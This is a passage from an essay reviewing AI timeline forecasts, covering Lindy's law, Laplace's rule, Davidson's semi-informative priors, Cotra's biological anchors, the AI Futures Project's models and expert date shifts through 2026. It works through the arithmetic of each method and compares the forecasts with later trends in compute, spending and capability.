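These figures are consistent, because an advance like reasoning models may be easier to match than one like deep learning. But the formula doesn't account for difficulty, and it gives a high chance whenever the last event was recent. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given a 75 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years, and in 2020 it would still have given 50 percent. By Alexander's reckoning, no advance that important has come since the transformer.

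Davidson is suspicious of this kind of reasoning in general. Applied to a month-old building, it predicts that the building will stand for about another month, although most buildings last far longer. Before a wait begins, people usually have reasons to expect it to be long. Lindy's law leaves those reasons out, so it tends to predict events too soon. It works better once a wait has lasted much longer than anyone first expected.

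Alexander thinks Lindy's law instead overestimates the wait for the next paradigm, and he treats it as an upper limit. He argues that growth in the number of researchers normally offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but that in AI the number has grown unusually fast and AI systems will soon add to it. However, growth was also rapid over the past nine years, and no advance in that time matched the transformer. More researchers will shorten the wait only if effort now grows faster than it did then.

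### Measuring the wait in effort

A forecaster could try to allow for growing effort by replacing years with effort in the formula. Then s is the total effort so far and t is the effort during the forecast period. If the total grows by 20 percent in a year, the chance of a breakthrough in that year is 0.2/1.2, or about 17 percent. If the total grows fivefold, as training compute has done each year, the chance is 4/5, or 80 percent.

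| What the forecaster counts | Growth a year | Chance within one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the transformer | – | 10% | 25% |
| Total researcher-years | 20% | 17% | 42% |
| Compute of the largest training run | fivefold | 80% | 99% |

Strictly, only effort since the transformer should count. With steady growth of 20 percent, that would raise the 17 percent figure to 20 percent, which is a small change compared with the difference between measuring effort by researchers and by compute.

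The gap is so large because the formula gives every doubling of s a 50% chance of producing the event, whatever s measures. The time since the transformer's introduction will next double in 2035, when it reaches 18 years, but compute that grows fivefold a year doubles about every five months. The compute version also fails badly when applied to the past. Nine years of fivefold growth multiply compute about two million times, so a forecaster who used this version in 2017 would have put the chance of going nine years without another breakthrough at about one in two million.

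The formula doesn't specify which quantity to use, so a forecaster must choose one using some theory of how effort leads to discoveries. The forecaster also needs a better starting assumption than an even chance per doubling.

### Laplace's rule

Lindy's law is closely related to an older rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on every one of the past N days. Dividing sunrises by days gives certainty, even after just three days. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first sunrise every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. After N sunrises, the chance of another is

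(N + 1) / (N + 2)

This is the share of sunrises in a record with two imaginary days added, one with a sunrise and one without. If something has never happened in N trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is therefore 1/(N + 2). Laplace's rule becomes Lindy's law when the trials are so short that time is continuous.

Davidson first applies Laplace's rule to human-level AI, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. AI became a research field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, and by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without success. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021 and a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036.

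Those figures rest on a very unlikely starting assumption. By the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It falls to 83 percent if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99 percent if each lasts a month, even though the research is the same.

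### Davidson's method

Davidson keeps the idea of imaginary trials but replaces the 50 percent with a first-trial probability, p, chosen to fit what people know about difficult projects. A low p also means that a forecaster should learn less from failure. Suppose two travelers see no rain during their first ten days in an unfamiliar country. The one who initially put the daily chance of rain at 1/2 should lower it to 1/12, but the one who started at 1/50 should lower it only to 1/60, because ten dry days are unsurprising when rain is thought to be rare.

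In general, after n failed trials the chance of success in the next one is 1/(1/p + n). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

The term 1/p − 1 is the number of imaginary failures, which go with one imaginary success. For human-level AI, Davidson's central value of p is 1/300 a year, so there are 299 imaginary failures. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the method, counts 65 real ones from 1956 to 2021. With 16 more years to try, the chance by 2036 is

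16 / (299 + 65 + 16) = 4.2%

Davidson's own count of 64 failures gives the same result. The table shows what other values of p would imply for forecasts made in 1956 and after 2020.

| First-trial probability | Chance within the first 50 years, as seen in 1956 | Chance by 2036, after failure up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 51% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 4.2% |
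| 1/1,000 | 5% | 1.5% |

Davidson arrives at 1/300 for p by comparing human-level AI with other goals. The most relevant are ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build. A cautious reading of their history puts the chance of success within a hundred years at 25 percent, which gives 1/300, and an optimistic reading gives 1/50. Mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 well-known open conjectures each year, although Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building human-level AI. Inventions that transformed work and society have been so rare that p should probably be below 1/130. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and accepts any value from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

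The other choices matter less when p is this low. Starting the count in 2000, when computers as powerful as the brain may first have become affordable, raises the estimate from 4.2 percent to 4.8 percent. Using half an imaginary success instead of one, which Davidson also considers reasonable, gives each failure more weight and lowers the estimate from 4.2 percent to 3.6 percent. The same change cuts Alexander's estimate from 25 percent to 13 percent, because Lindy's law has no low first-trial probability to limit the effect.

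### Why a trial is a percentage increase

Counting years treats 1960, when AI had a handful of researchers, the same as 2020. To include the amount of research, Davidson also uses 1 percent increases in total researcher-years as trials. Under Jones's equation, with φ below 1 and no duplicated work, the research of every year so far adds up to a level of technology

A = k · H^(1/(1−φ))

where H is the total number of researcher-years so far and k is a constant. If φ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, and a 1 percent increase in H raises A by about 2 percent. It does so whether H is a thousand researcher-years or a million. If every 1 percent improvement in technology has the same chance of reaching the goal, every 1 percent increase in H does too.

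Davidson also objects to counting each researcher-year as a trial. In a field that grows exponentially, most of the research happens in the last few years of any period. A forecaster in 1956 would then have had to think success much more likely around fifty years later than around thirty or seventy, which is strangely precise for someone who has no idea how hard the problem is. Even after a thousand years of growing effort and constant failure, the forecaster would still have to consider the next year as promising as ever. Counting each percentage increase in research as a trial avoids both problems, because it spreads the forecaster's uncertainty over many possible scales of effort.

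The new kind of trial needs its own first-trial probability. Davidson assumes that the figure of 1/300 a year suits a field whose total research grows at an ordinary pace, and takes this to be 4.3 percent a year, the average growth of American research effort since 1930 in the data of Bloom and colleagues. AI research had been growing by about 11 percent a year, judging by the number of published papers. Growth of 11 percent produces 2.48 times as many 1 percent steps as growth of 4.3 percent. The 65 failed years therefore count as 161.1 ordinary years, and the next 16 count as 39.7:

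39.7 / (299 + 161.1 + 39.7) = 7.9%

The chance less than doubles, although there are two and a half times as many trials, because faster growth in the past also means more failures. With growth of 21 percent a year, the chance would be 11 percent, and with growth of 3 percent, it would be 3.2 percent.

This calculation depends only on how fast the field has grown, not on how many researchers it has. If AI had always grown by 4.3 percent a year, the forecast would again be 4.2 percent, even when the field was larger than ever.

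### What happens when growth slows

For computing power, Davidson counts each 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute used to train a model so far. Fivefold annual growth produces 162 such increases a year. Twofold growth produces only 70, or 43 percent as many. Spending could still set a record every year at the slower rate, because twofold growth would require budgets to rise by about a third annually if chips keep improving at their recent rate.

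Lindy's law gives more sensible answers with these trials than with raw compute. If nine years at about 162 trials a year produced nothing as important as the transformer, the chance of such an advance in the next m trials is m/(1,456 + m). If fivefold growth continues, the next three years bring 485 trials and the chance is 25 percent, the same as with calendar years. The chance is lower if limits on chips, power or budgets slow that growth.

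| Growth in compute a year | When it would apply | Trials a year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | The recent trend continues | 162 | 25% |
| 3.6-fold | Training runs stop getting longer | 129 | 21% |
| 2.6-fold | Labs grow only as fast as world capacity | 96 | 17% |
| Twofold | Budgets rise by a third a year | 70 | 13% |
| 1.49-fold | Budgets stay flat while chips improve | 40 | 8% |

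If AI agents doubled the number of trials a year, however, the next three years would count as six and the chance would rise to 40 percent. That speedup would justify Alexander's optimism.

The table treats compute as the only input to breakthroughs. Davidson suggests that later work could combine researchers and compute in a single measure. If both had equal weight and the number of researchers kept growing by 20 percent a year, a fall in compute growth from fivefold to twofold a year would still cut the number of trials to 49 percent of what it would otherwise have been. Researchers would make up for little of the loss because their number grows much more slowly than compute.

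If only record training runs count as trials, a year in which no lab breaks the record contains no trials, even if labs spend billions of dollars on experiments. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute ever used in AI research, but found it too hard to measure and forecast. That total would be better for estimating the chance of a breakthrough, because researchers find new methods in experiments and mostly apply them in final training runs.

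### The spending assumptions of 2021

To turn compute trials into a forecast, Davidson had to guess how much the largest training run would cost by 2036. The most expensive run at the time, GPT-3's, had cost about $4.6 million. Davidson's conservative guess was $100 million, the aggressive one was $100 billion, and the central estimate used $1 billion. Davidson also assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold.

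Labs passed the conservative figure more than ten years early. Renting chips to repeat Grok 4's 2025 training run would cost $500 million to $1 billion. Measured in FLOP, Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶, compared with about 6.5 × 10²⁶ by 2036 in the conservative scenario. Going from GPT-3 to Grok 4 took 746 trials, nearly all of the 772 in the conservative scenario's sixteen years. With fivefold growth from Grok 4 onward, labs would reach the aggressive scenario around the end of 2029.

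Higher spending on compute raises the forecast only modestly. Davidson estimates that one doubling of total research contributes about as much as five doublings of compute. He bases this on an OpenAI finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result in image recognition 44-fold in seven years, while total AI research roughly doubled. With that ratio and p at 1/300 a year, the chance of human-level AI by 2036 is 7 percent in the conservative scenario and 13 percent in the aggressive one, which assumes a thousand times more spending.

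The faster growth brought more trials than Davidson expected, but all of them have failed so far, if the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees in November 2026 are a fair guide. A forecaster who repeats the calculation today has to add those failed trials to n.

Davidson's overall estimate was an 8 percent chance of human-level AI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. It gave 30 percent of the initial weight to each kind of trial (years, researcher-years and compute) and 10 percent to the possibility that human-level AI can't be built.

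### Objections and replies

The most obvious weakness is the first-trial probability, which influences the result more than any other input and rests on loose comparisons. Davidson agrees that the choice is highly subjective and that a reasonable person could differ from it by a factor of three or more. A forecaster can partly address this by starting with several values and reweighting them according to how well each fits the record. If 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weight, the failures up to 2020 reduce the weight on 1/10 to about 7 percent, because at that value success would probably have come already. The forecast for 2036 then drops from 9.5 to 5.4 percent. Past failures can rule out very optimistic values of p, but they can't distinguish well between 1/100 and 1/1,000.

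Davidson also concludes that, whatever the exact value, decades of failure are not a good reason to think success very unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of success by 2036 well below 5 percent must have believed, before the research started, that it would take centuries.

Another objection is that trials are not equally likely to succeed. In 1957, AI had no chance of reaching human level, because too many earlier steps were missing. Davidson tested versions of the calculation in which success requires several separate achievements, while keeping the chance of success within the first hundred years the same. Requiring two achievements raises the forecast from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9 percent. The forecast rises because these versions move probability from the earliest years to later ones.

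That reply works only if nobody knows how many achievements are still missing. If a forecaster is sure that several remain and that progress on one gives no evidence about progress on the others, the chance of making them all drops quickly. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of doing so by 2036 is 20 percent if one achievement is missing, 4 percent if two are and 0.8 percent if three are. The time to the next breakthrough is therefore a poor guide to the time to human-level AI for anyone who believes that several more breakthroughs are needed.

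The method also leaves out what AI can do. Davidson imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly reports on the amount of research and compute, and on whether human-level AI exists. At the end of 2026, with calendar years as trials, this forecaster would put the chance by 2036 at 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 percent, down from 4.2 percent at the end of 2020. Most of the drop comes from having fewer years left. But the chance for a single year also fell, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, even though in those six years AI went from GPT-3 to agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

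Davidson treats the result as a starting point that a forecaster should adjust in light of other evidence. In 2021 that meant lowering the estimate for the near future, since the best systems were nowhere near human level. Ruling out success before the end of 2025 cut the central estimate from 8 to 4.6 percent. Now that AI agents do a growing share of research, direct evidence seems to support raising the estimate instead. This evidence also deserves more weight than the starting point, because events since 2021 barely change the starting point.

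### From human-level AI to the next breakthrough

Davidson's numbers are for an event that has never happened, while breakthroughs like the transformer have happened several times. Davidson thinks the method can apply to other goals as long as nobody knows how hard they are, but only with inputs chosen for each goal. For the philosopher's stone, a forecaster should use a much lower first-trial probability, start the count centuries earlier and allow a larger chance that the goal is impossible. Davidson admits that such choices may not reflect small differences between goals.

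The value of 1/300 certainly doesn't carry over. When some trials have succeeded, the forecaster adds the real successes to the imaginary one, so after k successes in n trials the chance for the next trial is

(1 + k) / (1/p + n)

With Lu and colleagues' count of three breakthroughs in 14 years and p at 1/300, the chance of at least one more in three years is 4 percent, because the 299 imaginary failures outweigh the record since 2012. If the forecaster had expected about one breakthrough a decade and set p at 1/10, the chance would be 41 percent. With Laplace's 1/2, it would be 55 percent.

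Those last two figures are on either side of the 47 percent from a constant rate, so the more elaborate method adds little when each year counts as one trial. It is more useful for taking growth in effort into account. If effort grows as fast in the next three years as it did in the past 14, the estimate stays the same. If compute is the right measure and its growth falls to twofold a year, the next three years count as only about 1.3 of the earlier ones. With p at 1/10, that lowers the chance from 41 to about 20 percent.

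## How forecasts based on compute and spending have fared

Davidson's 2021 method turns the record of past effort into a probability. Other forecasters project compute and spending forward to estimate when they will be enough for human-level AI. The best-known forecasts of this kind go back to 2018, so their assumptions can now be compared with what labs did.

### OpenAI's 2018 trend and its price limit

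OpenAI's "AI and Compute", published in May 2018, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since AlexNet. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, had used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. OpenAI saw the trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years on existing types of hardware.

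*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long anyone could afford to keep doubling the computing power used in the largest AI experiments every 3.5 months. That pace means roughly tenfold growth a year, but the price of computing was falling tenfold only every four to twelve years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. If no company would spend more than $20 billion on one experiment, about the whole yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, companies could sustain the trend for roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could sustain it for five or six years by spending 1 percent of GDP, and much cheaper specialized chips might extend the limit to ten years.

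The trend ended sooner than that, for reasons other than money. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, some lab would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2020. Epoch AI dates the first such run, Grok 3, to February 2025. By Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute. Even repeating Grok 4's training would cost at most about $1 billion, a twentieth of Carey's limit for a private company. Epoch AI points to evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. Carey had called the figures upper bounds, so the calculation holds up, but it could only give the latest date by which the trend had to end.

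Carey also compared the trend with the computation needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the median estimate. Grok 4's training compute almost reached that in July 2025, more than four years later than the 2018 trend implied. The comparison is weak evidence of capability, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of more than 100 billion. Carey also assumed an algorithm that learns as efficiently as the brain, and the forecast does not settle whether anyone has found one.

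### Garfinkel's opposite reading

Many people took OpenAI's figures as a sign that powerful AI was closer than they had thought. Garfinkel drew the opposite conclusion in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. AI's achievements up to 2018 were already known, so if they had taken far more compute than people assumed, each unit of compute had achieved less.

Suppose a test score rose by 20 points between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. A researcher who thought compute had grown a hundredfold would credit each tenfold increase with 10 points. Growth of 300,000-fold is about five and a half tenfold increases, so each added less than 4 points. This correction doesn't change the forecast as long as compute keeps growing at the newly discovered rate, because the smaller gains come more often. It does change the forecast once growth slows, which Garfinkel expected to happen soon because such fast growth was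 hard to sustain.

He pointed out that people in other fields usually worry when research spending rises quickly. Drug companies have spent exponentially more while the pace of new drugs has stayed about the same. He allowed that faster growth does bring the date of human-level AI forward if a forecaster can estimate the compute it needs from separate evidence, such as the brain. But he doubted that anyone could make every step of that argument convincing.

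Garfinkel was right that growth would slow, as it fell from about tenfold a year to four- or fivefold. He was wrong to expect disappointing progress, since GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning models followed. AlphaGo Zero had used its compute to learn a single game, while later labs used theirs to train transformers on text about almost everything. The transformer's advantage over older designs also grows with scale, so the gains from compute before 2018 were not a reliable way to predict the gains afterwards.

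The transformer already existed when Garfinkel wrote, but nobody had yet trained a very large one. Compute growth slowed just as labs began to use a method that made each increase in compute more useful. His argument would be stronger in a future slowdown if no comparable method were ready to be scaled up.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors is the most detailed attempt at the exception Garfinkel described, but the general approach is older. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts have held up surprisingly well, although Moravec's change of thirty years shows how much they depend on the details.

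Cotra asked when a lab could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would be at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. She first estimated how much compute that would take with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI gives these central values and weights for her six estimates:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
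| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

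The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent of probability to all six estimates being much too low.

She then projected what labs could afford. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Combined, these trends would increase effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

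Cotra's model includes steady improvement in algorithms but has no separate term for breakthroughs, which she recognized might make an otherwise infeasible training run possible. She therefore thought the model understated the chance of transformative AI in later decades, when researchers would probably have found other ways to build it. The model gave an 8 percent chance before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as her median estimate, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

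### What the 2026 reassessment found

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander reviewed the forecast using John Crox's 2025 comparison of forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing but had left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was on algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 percent a year and Epoch AI puts at 200 percent. Alexander reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year overall, instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The expected figure is higher than 2.5-fold, presumably because it reflects the rapid rise in spending that Cotra predicted before 2025.

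The medium-horizon anchor requires about 10¹¹ times as much effective compute as GPT-3. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, reaching that level from GPT-3's takes about 11/log₁₀(G) years.

| Assumption | Growth a year | Year the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth Cotra expected | 3.6-fold | 2040 |
| Same, with algorithms improving 68% a year | 4.7-fold | 2037 |
| Same, with algorithms improving 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 2032 |
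| Growth in Epoch AI's data | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

The 68 percent comes from the image recognition study that Cotra mainly relied on. She lowered it because a transformative model might need progress on several problems at once, and because researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have been far too low. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her forecasting model.

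Algorithmic progress can speed up without researchers having more new ideas. If much of it came from using the transformer at larger scale, as the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest, it would slow as growth in compute slows. A corrected forecast for 2031 requires the fast rate to last only a few more years, but one for 2045 would depend heavily on that rate continuing.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method because he expected a new paradigm to make such calculations irrelevant. He argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, people would find something else first. Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but that the new paradigm hasn't appeared. He considers reasoning models too small a change to matter in a forecast that spans twelve factors of ten. That is true of Cotra's calculation, but Epoch AI found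 that capability rose two to three times as fast after reasoning models arrived, so anyone forecasting only the next few years would have needed to include them.

Other critics focused on uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research argued in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computing instead of ranges. This looks like the most useful criticism, because using a range for algorithmic progress would have given much more weight to early dates.

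A reader on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that she would have adjusted something else if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that she had almost no other data on algorithmic progress to choose from. The reader pointed out that she gave about five other reasons for an earlier date in her 2022 update, so the model did leave room for judgment. Neither argument settles what influenced her. The 2050 date also remains untested, since Alexander compared it with newer forecasts rather than with the arrival of human-level AI.

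### The AI Futures Project's model

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. Lifland said in a 2026 interview for AXRP (episode 50) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. They replaced the model behind it in December 2025.

The new model starts from benchmarks instead of the brain. It extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a lab's entire coding staff. It then projects effective compute from training compute, human researchers, computing power for experiments and the work of AI systems. Limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment can slow growth, while automated research can speed it up.

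The model represents new methods as gradual gains in software efficiency, and each gain takes more research than the last. After coding, it tracks "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and learn from experiments. If taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips. In most simulations, software contributes more than compute to progress toward human-level AI.

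The older model forecast a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one forecast it in 2032. Most of the delay came from modeling more carefully how AI speeds up research, not from disappointing results. Lifland's own median for an Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10 percent chance by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance after 2085. The AI Futures Project attributes the long wait in some simulations partly to slower growth in compute and research labor in later years.

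The dates then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's changed by a similar amount. The update attributes these changes partly to a new version of METR's test.

An update in the summer of 2026 from the AI Futures Project brought the dates forward slightly and added two other ways to estimate the compute required. One uses lab revenue. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. In a simplified version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

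uplift after t months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, and put the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the Automated Coder arrives after 21 months, in spring 2028. With Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound for the current uplift, 1.04, it takes 44 months. The evidence for the current uplift is poor. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 but probably underestimated the effect, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a survey.

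Kokotajlo became more confident because forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views.

It also checked *AI 2027* against events and found that progress had run at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Its forecasts now assume that labs go as fast as technically possible, so they do not apply if governments or labs slow down.

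### The case that the years to 2030 matter most

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, argued in 2025 that AI should be most likely to reach a major threshold while compute and research labor are growing fastest. Todd expected that growth to continue until about 2028 and slow between 2028 and 2032.

The argument depends on companies reaching several limits at about the same time. They could afford clusters costing tens of billions of dollars, but another tenfold expansion would cost hundreds of billions, and the one after that trillions. At the rate chips were then selling, AI chips would use about 4 percent of American electricity by 2028, so tenfold growth would bring that to 40 percent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make five times as many AI chips by taking capacity from other products, but making fifty times as many would be very hard. Labs would also run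 out of qualified people if they had to double their research staff every one to three years.

Slower growth has a large effect on the forecast. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute rises a thousandfold in about three years. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew only 50 percent a year, the same increase would take eight and a half years. Todd therefore expected either AI that can substantially help with AI research by about 2030, or much slower progress afterwards, and gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds.

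Todd also applied this reasoning to new methods. Advances such as reasoning models had appeared every one or two years, so at least one more seemed likely within four years, with some chance of an advance as important as deep learning. After that, slower growth in compute and staff would make discoveries rarer, which is consistent with Davidson's proportional count of effort. If each experiment had the same chance of success, the years after 2030 would be at least as promising, because labs would be running more experiments than ever.

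So far, money has been less of an obstacle than Todd's argument suggested. Epoch AI notes that industry capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Chip supply still looks like a real limit. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing only 20 percent a year. He expects AI to use a huge share of the world's chips and memory by 2030, after which labs could no longer grow by taking supply from phones and computers.

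A funding collapse could make the slowdown start sooner. Alexander guessed on Astral Codex Ten that it would delay progress by only a year or two, because a rich company such as Google could buy its rivals' data centers cheaply and hire their researchers. A reader objected that nobody would then invest in new chip factories, so the computing power added each year would stop growing. This objection applies most to the 2030s, because factories take years to build.

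### How expert dates changed in 2025 and 2026

Experts have never agreed closely on when human-level AI will arrive. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, according to the AI Futures Project. People who follow the subject closely generally gave much earlier dates, but many moved theirs later during 2025. Reasoning models seemed to generalize less than people had hoped, and agents were unreliable. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take another decade to make agents work.

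Opinion reversed within two months. Programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects on its own, and Karpathy began to describe agents as a powerful alien tool. Wiblin knows of no new architecture or method of continual learning behind the change. The most likely explanation is that more compute and reinforcement learning made each step reliable enough for a long chain of steps to succeed. A gradual improvement can therefore look like a breakthrough to users once it makes a tool worth using.

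By July 2026, Wiblin's expected date for human-level AI had moved about a year earlier, a shift he thought was typical of people who follow the subject closely. In January, he had considered fully automated AI research imaginable in 2028 and plausible by 2029 or 2030, but by July he considered it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. His reasons included the arrival of useful agents, rapid revenue growth and Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its own research.

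He had also become less worried about the cost of letting models think for longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3 percent of a human worker's, even as the tasks got longer.

Two of the trends Wiblin reviewed show the danger of extrapolating from a short record. Anthropic's Mythos model made about six months of normal progress in three months, but its successor returned to the earlier pace. He suggests that Anthropic had trained a much larger model sooner than expected. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May, after growing at a rate that would have multiplied it 85-fold in a year. At that rate, it would have passed $140 billion by August, but third-quarter revenue was $68 billion annualized.

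### Continuing without a breakthrough, or stalling

Some forecasters expect existing trends to be enough to automate AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It assumes current growth in compute and algorithmic progress, but not full automation of coding or superhuman research taste. Its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032. By 2035, most simulations produce between 300 and 3,000 times as much research output. The paper concludes that extremely powerful AI doesn't require a fast feedback loop, but its date depends on compute growth continuing into the years when Todd expects it to slow.

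Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that transformative AI within one to four years was consistent with existing trends. Christiano meant that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence ruling out such dates, which is a weaker claim than a forecast.

People who expect current methods to stall usually name a missing ability. In 2025, several of Patel's interviews centered on the idea that AI could not do important jobs without continual learning (learning from experience while in use) or some other major change in design. Agents have since become useful without continual learning. Kokotajlo has been unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, but he still considers continual learning and learning from little data the two most plausible obstacles.

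The best remaining evidence for a stall comes from work without quick, clear feedback. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that the company Andon Labs had an AI agent run. The agent hired two baristas and arranged electricity, but it sometimes forgot to order food and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Outsiders don't know how well the skills AI learns from tasks a computer can check transfer to managing a business or a research program.

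Wiblin wrote in July that the renaissance he had once expected in AI mathematics had not arrived, but two months later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That result weakens the case for a general stall, though the evidence would still fit a stall limited to tasks without clear feedback. Choosing research directions is one of those tasks, so such a stall could slow the search for new methods even while AI kept improving at mathematics and programming.
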